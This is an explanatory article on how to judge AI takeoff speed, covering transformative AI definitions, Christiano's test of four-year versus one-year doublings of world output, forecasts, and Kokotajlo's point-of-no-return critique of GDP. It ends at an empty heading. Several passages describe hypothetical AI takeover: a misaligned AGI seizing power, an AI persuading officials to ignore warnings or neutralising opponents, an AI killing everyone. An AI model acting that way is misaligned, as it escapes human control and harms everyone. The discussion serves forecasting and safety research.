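# Economic and technical milestones for judging the speed of AI takeoff

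## What takeoff speed means and why it needs milestones

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having limited influence to far exceeding human ability or transforming the world, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known categories in *Superintelligence* (2014): a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) repeats these categories but notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are "generally ambiguous". Forecasters therefore need milestones, specific events that mark the start and end of a takeoff, before anyone can check a prediction that it will last two years.

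The speed of a takeoff is separate from its date. A takeoff that begins in 2070 and lasts a week, for example, is late but fast. Pace, in an entry on the LessWrong forum, uses "timelines" for how long AI will take to reach some milestone, such as human level, and "takeoff speeds" for how progress runs after human level. Speed and date do affect each other, though. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can. If training AGI takes a fixed amount of computing power, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because weaker systems will have done less to speed up the work along the way.

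Takeoff can be smooth and still be fast. A quantity that doubles every month grows without jumps, yet after a year it is 4,096 times as large. AI progress could pass through every intermediate level and still leave people no time to react to any of them. Progress could also be sudden but slow overall, since a discovery might produce one large improvement, with decades of slow work before the next. Smoothness mainly affects whether anyone can predict the steep part by extending earlier trends.

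Takeoff speed matters because it affects how much time people have to act. Davidson explains that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the AI transition turns out. Safety researchers also have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still harmless, the period when their work probably helps most. And progress has less time to spread around the world, so a single company or state is more likely to end up far ahead of everyone else.

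### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Takeoff speed can mean the speed of capability takeoff, which is the rise in what AI systems can do, or of impact takeoff, which is the rise in their effects on the world. For economic impact, Davidson measures the time between the point when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output and a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as economic growth about ten times faster than before.

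Fast capability takeoff makes fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. If AI passes human ability within months, but regulation, safety worries and other bottlenecks keep it out of most workplaces and ease only over several decades, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. If delays in adoption shrink as the systems improve, the effects bunch together at the end and impact takeoff is the faster of the two. In Davidson's extreme version, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI (one whose goals conflict with people's) suddenly takes power by force. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important, and also harder to forecast because more things influence it.

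Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put deployment between capability and impact in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later it becomes part of widely used products, and later still it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, since software spreads over the internet almost at once and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

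A 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss shows how much the distinction matters. The median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may come from wording, since different framings of the same definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

### Transformative AI

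The most common end marker for an impact takeoff is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that "precipitates" a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted a term that did not require AI to resemble a human mind. By contrast, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the terms *human-level AI* and *artificial general intelligence* direct most of the concern towards systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. An AI that only generated and tested scientific hypotheses could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense even if it were useless at most other jobs.

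Because that definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016. Finally, it would qualify if AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of the transition. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant an extremely large change and warned that other people use phrases like "transformative technologies" and "4th industrial revolution" for different things.

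Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, as quoted in a forecasting question by the Metaculus user nostramus, defines transformative AI as software that would make world output grow ten times faster, at 20–30% a year instead of the present 2–3%, *if people used it everywhere that it would be profitable to use it*. The tenfold figure comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850.

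Because of the condition at the end, Cotra's definition is about what AI could do to the economy, even though it includes a growth figure. Software could meet the definition while the law kept it out of every office and factory and growth stayed at 3%. No statistical office could directly confirm that the definition had been met, because nobody observes the economy in which AI has already been put to every profitable use.

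Karnofsky's wording has its own problem, which the forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* illustrates with a hypothetical. Suppose the AI of 2025, with no further progress, would take ten years to bring about an industrial revolution, while the AI of 2026 would take only one. The 2026 systems would bring about the change first, but the 2025 systems were also capable of it. If that capability makes the 2025 systems transformative, the term can apply long before anything dramatic happens, and on some readings it already does.

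Other writers use the phrase more strictly or more loosely. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use it for systems that can automate essentially all work. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on Karnofsky's own blog, requires only AI powerful enough to produce a "new, qualitatively different future". An AI scientist that could not run a warehouse might pass Karnofsky's tests and fail Trammell and Korinek's, so two forecasts of "transformative AI" can give different dates just because they define it differently.

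### World output and its doubling times

World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Coefficient Giving describes two ways it could double. People could make twice as many things of the same value, or the same number of things, each worth twice as much. Growth has always been a mix of the two.

Forecasters switch between annual growth rates and doubling times, often within one argument. If output grows at a steady rate and doubles every *T* years, the annual growth rate is *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1, or equivalently, *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

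| Time for output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Shortening the doubling time from 23 years to 8 adds six percentage points of annual growth, but shortening it from two years to one adds fifty-nine. Cotra's range of 20–30% annual growth corresponds to doubling times of about 3.8 to 2.6 years, which is why the same definition is also stated as a world economy that more than doubles within four years.

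The arithmetic also helps in comparing public predictions, some of which are stated as growth rates and others as doublings. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of about 10–15% a year, or a doubling every five to seven years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives a figure of 30% a year or more, which means a doubling in 2.6 years or less. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which the article takes to mean growth of 100% a year. All three rates would be extraordinary by the standards of the past century, but only Aschenbrenner's and Douglas's reach Cotra's threshold.

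### The same history, slow or fast

The choice of markers can greatly affect how fast a takeoff appears. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely changes the total, so AI may have no major effect on world output until it is nearly transformative.

In a hypothetical example that shows the size of the effect, the ordinary economy starts at 100 units and grows 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.1 units and doubles every year. Total growth is only 4.4% in the fifth year, but it passes 5% in the sixth and reaches 19% in the ninth and 30% in the tenth. Davidson uses the time from 5% growth to 20% growth as one measure of takeoff speed, and by that measure this takeoff lasts about four years. Measured from when AI makes up a thousandth of the economy to when it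 makes up half, it lasts a little over ten years. The two measures give different durations even though AI output doubles every year throughout.

The end marker is equally unsettled. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of forecasts from November 2026, lists what people may mean when they say how long is left, including the arrival of a particular capability, an effect in the physical world, the point of no return, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and a visible takeover by AI. Mowshowitz thinks the start of self-accelerating AI research and the loss of human control are both more likely to be gradual than to happen at one identifiable instant. It can still be useful to name a point by which each has clearly happened, much as historians date the Industrial Revolution without naming the day.

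### What makes a good milestone

A good milestone should be observable, so that people who disagreed beforehand will agree afterwards about whether it has happened. Many popular milestones don't meet this standard. In the comments on the forum post *Broad Timelines*, one reader objects that nobody could say when half the population had become "permanently unemployable" rather than merely unemployed, and that such milestones stop being useful as they get close. The reply is that no more precise definition would serve the same purpose. That answer is reasonable for someone planning a career, but much less so for someone scoring a forecast.

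A milestone should also come early enough to act on. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* rejects using the point when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, because that point comes after the events that matter. World output has a similar weakness. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators, which may move only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

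A milestone should also be hard to reach unless the development it represents has occurred. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, are known to be weak in this respect. Sarma and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers can train for the test, and test questions leak into the training data. Leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between top models within two years of release.

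Finally, a milestone should not depend on law or fashion. The number of prescriptions that AI writes depends as much on medical regulation as on AI, and the date a machine wins at a board game may depend on when a company decided the publicity was worth paying for. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* suggests that an ideal target might depend only on the AI's own properties. That seems right for capability takeoff, but it can't work for impact takeoff because laws and habits help determine the impact. The best a forecaster can do there is state their assumptions about those laws and habits.

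No single milestone does well on all four counts, and the early ones tend to be the hardest to observe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what evidence would change their minds. Coding ability, which outsiders can test, came up eight times, including when AI would manage tasks that take a person 40 hours. A tenfold boost to AI researchers' productivity, or something close to it, came up three times. It may be the more telling sign, but companies hold the records that would show it. Two participants would watch for companies keeping their best models to themselves, in which case outsiders couldn't test those models' coding ability either.

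### Which comes first

People who agree on how to define every milestone can still disagree about the order in which they will occur. To get at this disagreement, nostramus wrote a Metaculus question asking whether AGI will come before or after world output first grows by 25% in a year.

On one view, AI that is still worse than the best people spreads through ordinary businesses, and economic growth climbs for years before anything superhuman exists. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, holds a view like this. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

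Others expect AI to transform AI research first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even with no new chips. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and expects it to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. If AI research is transformed first, the acceleration could be well advanced inside a few companies while national accounts still showed normal growth.

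The remaining possibility is that superhuman capability arrives with little warning of either sort, because progress jumps, regulation has held back every visible use, or the companies developing it have kept it secret. Output figures would give years of notice under the first order and perhaps none under the second, where only measurements of AI research would help, and even those measurements might come too late under the third.

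## Doublings of world output as the test of a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano's "Takeoff speeds", a February 2018 essay on the blog The Sideways View, turned the disagreement about order into a yes-or-no test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano expected the same pattern at longer scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

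Christiano used faster economic growth as a proxy for the many consequences of incredibly powerful AI because it is simple and, he thought, a good barometer for the rest, including large military advantages. He expected less advanced but still very powerful AI to come some years earlier and raise growth to perhaps 50% a year. If he is right, weaker systems will have transformed the world before the most dangerous ones arrive. Such a takeoff is "slow" only in relative terms, since a four-year doubling of output requires growth at about six times the present rate.

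### When the four years must end

If "before" means only that a four-year doubling must finish before a one-year doubling does, every takeoff counts as slow. Suppose growth runs at 3% a year and then jumps overnight to a pace that doubles output in twelve months. A four-year window that ends ten and a half months after the jump contains a little over three years of ordinary growth and most of the one-year doubling, which together are enough to double output. The window ends before the one-year doubling is complete, so even this overnight jump counts as a slow takeoff.

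The four-year interval must therefore end before the one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts reads the test this way, and also counts an earlier doubling that took less than four years.

A steadily accelerating economy passes this test. If output starts at 100 and successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, it reaches 200 in year 16, 400 in year 24, 800 in year 28, 1,600 in year 30 and 3,200 in year 31. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, and the eight-year doubling ends four years before the two-year doubling begins. But statisticians could not confirm the four-year doubling until year 28, which leaves two years' notice of the one-year doubling.

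The two versions of the test can give different results. An economy could grow 3% a year for decades, then double over four years, then double in one. It would pass the main test but narrowly fail the eight-before-two version, because its first two-year doubling would begin partway through the four-year one, and output would have grown by only 86% in the eight years before that point.

### Smooth growth that counts as fast

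Now take the earlier split between AI and the rest of the economy, with much faster growth in AI. The AI sector makes up 1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the other 99% grows 3% a year. If total output starts at 1, then after *t* years it is

*Y*(*t*) = 0.99 × 1.03^*t* + 0.01 × 10^*t*

The first one-year doubling begins when *Y*(*t* + 1) = 2*Y*(*t*), which gives (10/1.03)^*t* ≈ 12, or *t* ≈ 1.09. Output is then about 1.146, of which AI contributes 11%. Four years earlier, if both sectors were already growing at these rates, output was about 0.908. It therefore grew by only 26% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff counts as fast, even though output never jumps and the AI sector grows at the same rate throughout.

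*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the same point with a sketched curve. AI's starting share of 1% hardly matters, because a smaller AI sector would reach the same stage later, and the four years before it would look much the same. The result depends on how fast AI grows, with the rest of the economy again assumed to grow at 3%.

| Yearly growth of the AI sector | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before | Takeoff |
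|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 213% | Slow |
| 3-fold | 49% | 119% | Slow |
| 4-fold | 33% | 67% | Fast |
| 5-fold | 24% | 49% | Fast |
| 10-fold | 11% | 26% | Fast |

The boundary lies at about 3.2-fold growth a year. Christiano, replying to the post, got almost the same answer with simpler arithmetic. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%. Over the preceding four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling.

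Christiano thought AI's economic output was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote that reply. He still expected a significantly slower takeoff than the sum implies, mainly because AI and people are complements, meaning they produce more together than they would separately. AI would then add a lot to output while people still handled whatever it couldn't do. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would create enough complementarity to make takeoff unambiguously slow. He also noted that computers and other capital would grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour, and that part of AI's growth came from a surge of investment that could not continue at the same pace.

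Other considerations point towards a faster takeoff. If companies use half of their AI labour for AI research, progress could speed up once that labour equals millions of human workers, long before it equals billions. Another participant in the exchange thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said that changing their mind on this would make a slow takeoff seem likely. The two-sector argument seems to depend mainly on this question, because its model assumes perfect substitution, and that assumption produces most of the abruptness.

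Recent revenue figures are mostly on the fast side of the line. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200–300% in 2025, or three- to fourfold, and Anthropic's by around 800%, or ninefold. But the test depends on growth in the last few years before AI rivals the rest of the economy, and AI is nowhere near that size. A sector with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in a little over four years if it grew ninefold each year, and in more than eight if it grew threefold. Christiano thought slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

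### Historical precedents

AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for takeoffs that were fast in Christiano's sense. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double, then checked whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long. It found two cases that apparently had no such earlier doubling. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without any earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Farming began during that period, around 9000 BC.

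The Industrial Revolution is not on the list because it was slow by this test. The growth rate rose about tenfold, but over a century and a half, which left time for doublings of intermediate length.

In one near miss, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, having not doubled in the previous 1,200. The case does not technically qualify because output did double within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth only made up the loss. A comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also treats the growth around 1350 as an artefact of recovery from various disasters.

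The data behind this search are poor. AI Impacts used a Wikipedia table that draws mostly on estimates the economist J. Bradford DeLong made in 1998, which reach back to one million BC. The older of the two exceptions depends on an extrapolation. Towards the end of the period before 10,000 BC, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at the same pace. In May 2020, AI Impacts also added a warning that the spreadsheet used for the search was "temporarily wrong". The search gives some reason to think that a fast takeoff would be the first in about 5,000 years, but it is weak evidence about how likely one is, because history contains so few changes of this size.

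### Disasters, pauses and takeovers

Taken literally, the test counts a recovery from a collapse in output as a doubling. If a war halved world output and the economy recovered over the next four years, output would have doubled in four years with no help from AI. A recovery in one year would count as a fast takeoff. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* avoids this problem by using the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in *every* previous year. Christiano's test should likewise count a doubling only if output ends at least twice as high as its highest level before the interval began.

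A deliberate pause is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, the AI sector grows tenfold a year and reaches 9% of output after one year. If governments then limit it to doubling annually for five years, total output doubles in about three and a half years, and the first one-year doubling can begin only later, as the limit ends, so the same technology produces a slow takeoff. If governments instead keep capable AI out of the economy for a decade and then lift the restrictions all at once, output might double within a year with no four-year doubling before it. Rewording the test can't remove this difficulty, because the test measures what actually happens to the economy, which depends partly on policy, so forecasting its result always involves forecasting politics.

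Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a fast takeoff, gives a stranger example in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the essay. He imagines a group using fairly crude AI to persuade voters and politicians in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more house-building, after which world output doubles over four years. This counts as a slow takeoff, mostly because of migration, even though more powerful AI later kills everyone.

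Yudkowsky's main expectation fits the test even less well. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth accelerating from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky objected that he instead expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, Yudkowsky is happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. If it doesn't count, neither doubling happens and the test can't be applied. It makes more sense to count such a takeover as fast, because Christiano claimed that weaker AI would transform the economy first, and in this scenario it doesn't.

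The test may also never apply, because there may be no takeoff to classify. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes a conventional view in which growth falls to 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and more countries catch up with the technological frontier. Output would then take at least 28 years to double.

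### What forecasters expect

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) uses Christiano's test almost word for word. In April 2025, the community forecast for a slow takeoff, based on 221 people, was 57%, with a range of 40–65%. The eight-before-two version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), had a forecast of 61% from only 45 people.

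The 57% is hard to reconcile with the forecast on a simpler question. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) asked whether this would happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A slow takeoff by 2050 would require such an interval, so its probability can't be higher than 43%. Christiano's question is due to resolve in January 2050, but its wording sets no deadline. Forecasters may be counting later takeoffs, or estimating how likely a takeoff is to be slow if one occurs. In either case, 57% is not the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050.

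Metaculus forecasters also expect AGI to come before explosive growth. They estimate that 3.35 years will pass between AGI and the first year in which output exceeds that of every previous year by 25%. That is compatible with a slow takeoff, because the test compares doublings only with each other. Output could double in the four years after AGI arrives, and the one-year doubling could follow. Many forecasters doubt that growth will get that high. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gives only a 58% chance that output will grow by at least 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI.

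Christiano has become less confident of a slow takeoff. He originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported a figure of about a third. In the reply on the two-sector model, he raised it to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and his probability for a sudden leap in AI's abilities had fallen below 10%. The increase therefore reflects the boundary's position more than a change in his view of how AI develops.

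Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts search, is a critic of GDP as a measure of takeoff. He gave a 70% chance of a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense, but about 85% when the test was doublings of world output. He explained the difference with a list by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, of everything a slow takeoff requires. Someone has to build AI capable of doubling the world economy, businesses have to use it for a wide variety of purposes, and regulators have to let them. The process needs up to four years, and it has to finish before anyone builds superintelligence.

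The time requirement becomes harder to meet as forecasts for superintelligence get shorter. If output grew 3% in both 2025 and 2026, a four-year doubling could finish by the end of 2028 only if output then grew about 37% a year for two years. To finish by the end of 2029, it would need to grow about 25% a year for three years. There is little sign of either. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates twelve indicators monthly, finds no decisive evidence of an economic takeoff. Anyone who expects output to start doubling every year before 2030 is therefore predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, unless they also expect growth to rise sharply almost immediately.

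## What output figures can miss

Kokotajlo also has a more basic objection to measuring takeoff by world output. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), he argues that the most important moment may pass while growth still looks normal. Separately, other writers have warned that official figures may not show an enormous change in what the economy can make, even after it has happened.

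### The argument from the point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that people want forecasts to help them decide what to work on, so the date that matters to them is the point of no return, after which their work can no longer make a difference. He argues that this may come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a developer has built and contained a superhuman system, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rivals are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI earns so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown.

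Kokotajlo treats faster growth, meaning 9% a year or more, as a result of advances in AI. He considers fusion power, space mining and 3D printing as other possible causes, but thinks none of them is likely to raise growth that much within twenty years. The point of no return would also result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after a different delay.

Suppose AI that can raise growth arrives in year 0 and takes five years to spread, while AI that can outmanoeuvre its opponents arrives in year 3 and takes six months to do so. The point of no return then comes a year and a half before growth accelerates, even though the economically useful AI was invented first. Output is a reliable guide to when that point will come only if the two abilities arrive at similar times and take similar periods to have their effects. Kokotajlo thinks anyone who relies on output has to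 show that they do.

Kokotajlo also gives reasons to expect the point of no return before economic growth accelerates. Speeding up the whole economy probably means automating many jobs, so the AI must cost less than the workers it replaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the power behind a political faction. New products need factories and have to compete with established firms, which may take longer than a war; Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI may not need to seize power if it can persuade officials to keep ignoring the few people who warn about it. Rival states might keep their best AI off the market, or AI propaganda might wreck public debate before AI is good at much else. Destruction may also be easier than growth. He says that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate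 the world economy.

This list makes it plausible that the point of no return and the acceleration of growth are several years apart, but it doesn't establish which comes first. Kokotajlo doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, and he accepts that the point of no return might come when growth accelerates, or years later. His conclusion about dates requires only that the two could easily be far apart.

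### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's main historical analogy is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. By then it had long been too late for most of the conquered peoples to change the outcome. He warns against relying heavily on the comparison, partly because it is unclear what in that history corresponds to a misaligned AI.

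A commenter disputed the dates, using population as a rough guide to output. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World population growth rose too, but only from 0.09% to 0.18%. Britain's figures would therefore have shown the acceleration earlier and more clearly than world totals, and the commenter suggested using national figures instead. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure, because growth should speed up there first. He thought most of his argument still held under that measure, since the point of no return had already passed by 1700. But he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had believed.

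### Other signs of a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo would judge takeoff speed by conditions in the period leading up to the point of no return. Takeoff is slower, in his sense, the more of these hold:

- Smaller AI failures come before the catastrophic ones, so people can learn from them.
- The important AI systems differ from one another, rather than all being adapted copies of one model.
- Many more people are seriously worried about AI.
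- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world has already become strange, with important changes happening quickly.

Takeoff can be fast by the test based on doublings of output but slow by these conditions, or the reverse. In one scenario, businesses take years to deploy AI widely enough to affect growth, while everyone can see how profitable and capable it is becoming. Research then accelerates uncontrollably, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%. This takeoff is fast by the output test, even though people had years of warning. In the opposite scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It quickly neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by the output test, even though people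 had almost no time to react.

None of the five conditions has a threshold, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether takeoff had been slow. Kokotajlo accepts this and prefers a rough measure of what matters to a precise measure of something else. The lack of precision makes forecasting harder, and the point of no return has the same problem because control may be lost gradually over years.

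### Replies and second thoughts

Kokotajlo answers the objection that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that a noticeable acceleration might require automating something like 30% of the tasks people do, and by then AI might well be able to do whatever a point of no return requires. The 30% is only an illustration, but the reply counters the assumption that a few profitable products would be enough to move world output.

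Christiano disagreed with Kokotajlo. He argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Matthew Barnett offered evidence in Kokotajlo's favour in the comments on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them.

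In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo stood by it and said he referred to it constantly. He thought most AI risk came from scenarios where the point of no return arrives before growth accelerates. Christiano's argument had helped him but had not changed his position much, and he still wanted more people to argue the other side.

### How a revolution drops out of the index

The measurement problem would remain even if growth and the point of no return arrived together. Real output growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each good grows, weighted by that good's share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes it for consumption as

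*g* = Σ *σᵢgᵢ*

where *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of good *i* and *σᵢ* is its share of spending. A good that takes up almost none of people's spending adds almost nothing to the total, however fast its quantity grows.

Suppose a $100 basket is half software and half nursing care, and people always buy the two in the same proportions. If software becomes ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, so $100 buys 1.82 baskets. If software becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs $50.005, and $100 buys 2.00. Software is a thousand times cheaper in the second case than in the first, but output is only 10% higher. After the first tenfold fall in price, software is only 9% of spending, so making it even cheaper adds little to output.

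The result depends on how people respond to the lower price. If they keep spending half their money on software and buy far more of it, its share doesn't shrink.

| How people respond | Real output if software is 10 times cheaper | Real output if software is 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Buy software and care in fixed proportions | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Keep spending half their money on software | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |

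John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* generalises from cases like the one in the first row. The price of a transistor has fallen at least a trillionfold since 1960, yet real output in the United States has grown only about sixfold. Wentworth concludes that output figures mostly track the goods that technology has changed least, and that they would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI.

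In the comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Ege Erdil objected that the weights work as they should. Sending spacecraft to Mars could become a billion times cheaper without making people much better off, and output figures *should* then barely move. Wentworth replied that he was asking whether anyone could tell from the curve that a revolution had occurred, not using output to measure wellbeing. That seems the right question for a takeoff milestone, but the answer depends on which row of the table AI resembles. AI that could do almost any job would leave fewer slow-changing goods to dominate the index than transistors did.

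### Which year's prices

Measured growth also depends on which prices are used to value output. In Wentworth's example, an economy makes three units each of apples and brass, all at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output grows from $6 to $18, or 200%, at the old prices, but only from $3.30 to $4.50, or 36%, at the new ones.

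In 1996, American statisticians replaced the single base year with chaining, which compares each period with its neighbour and links the results. For apples and brass, the geometric mean of the two answers gives growth of about 102%. Chaining weakens Wentworth's claim about a smooth curve, because a good's growth counts heavily while it is still expensive. Wentworth grants that rapid progress in one sector can raise chained growth for a few years before falling prices shrink that sector's weight.

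Valuing output at old prices would not solve the measurement problem. Trammell imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. At today's prices, this would count as an economic explosion, although people would gain only free orange juice. The standard methods can also disagree. Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf found in *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity* that three popular measures grew at considerably different rates in the postwar United States.

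### New goods and free ones

Free services get no weight in GDP because nobody pays for them, though people say they would pay a lot to keep their search engines. A project called GDP-B tries to measure the value of such products by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Trammell regards the omission as a measurement problem that good enough surveys could solve.

New goods cause a deeper problem. In one of his examples, the quantity of food grows 5% a year until someone invents string quartets, whose quantity grows only 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But as they get their fill of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, people have the same food they would have had anyway, yet measured output is lower than if nobody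 had invented quartets. The index avoids such results in general only if everyone, rich or poor, divides their spending in the same proportions.

Spending can keep shifting from abundant goods to scarce ones indefinitely. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In Trammell's model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then its share of spending has fallen to zero, and measured growth never changes. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) shows that measured growth can also stay positive without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

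Full automation doesn't guarantee much faster growth in output. If each robot can build *A* robots a year and the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output, the number of robots grows at a rate of *sA*. Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests that growth could be six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today. But he gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, permanently limits output before growth gets more than ten times faster. If that doesn't happen, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at or below that level anyway, for reasons that include new goods. Together, these estimates imply a probability of 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2 that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, which is roughly Cotra's threshold for transformative AI.

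### Late, unrecorded or caused by something else

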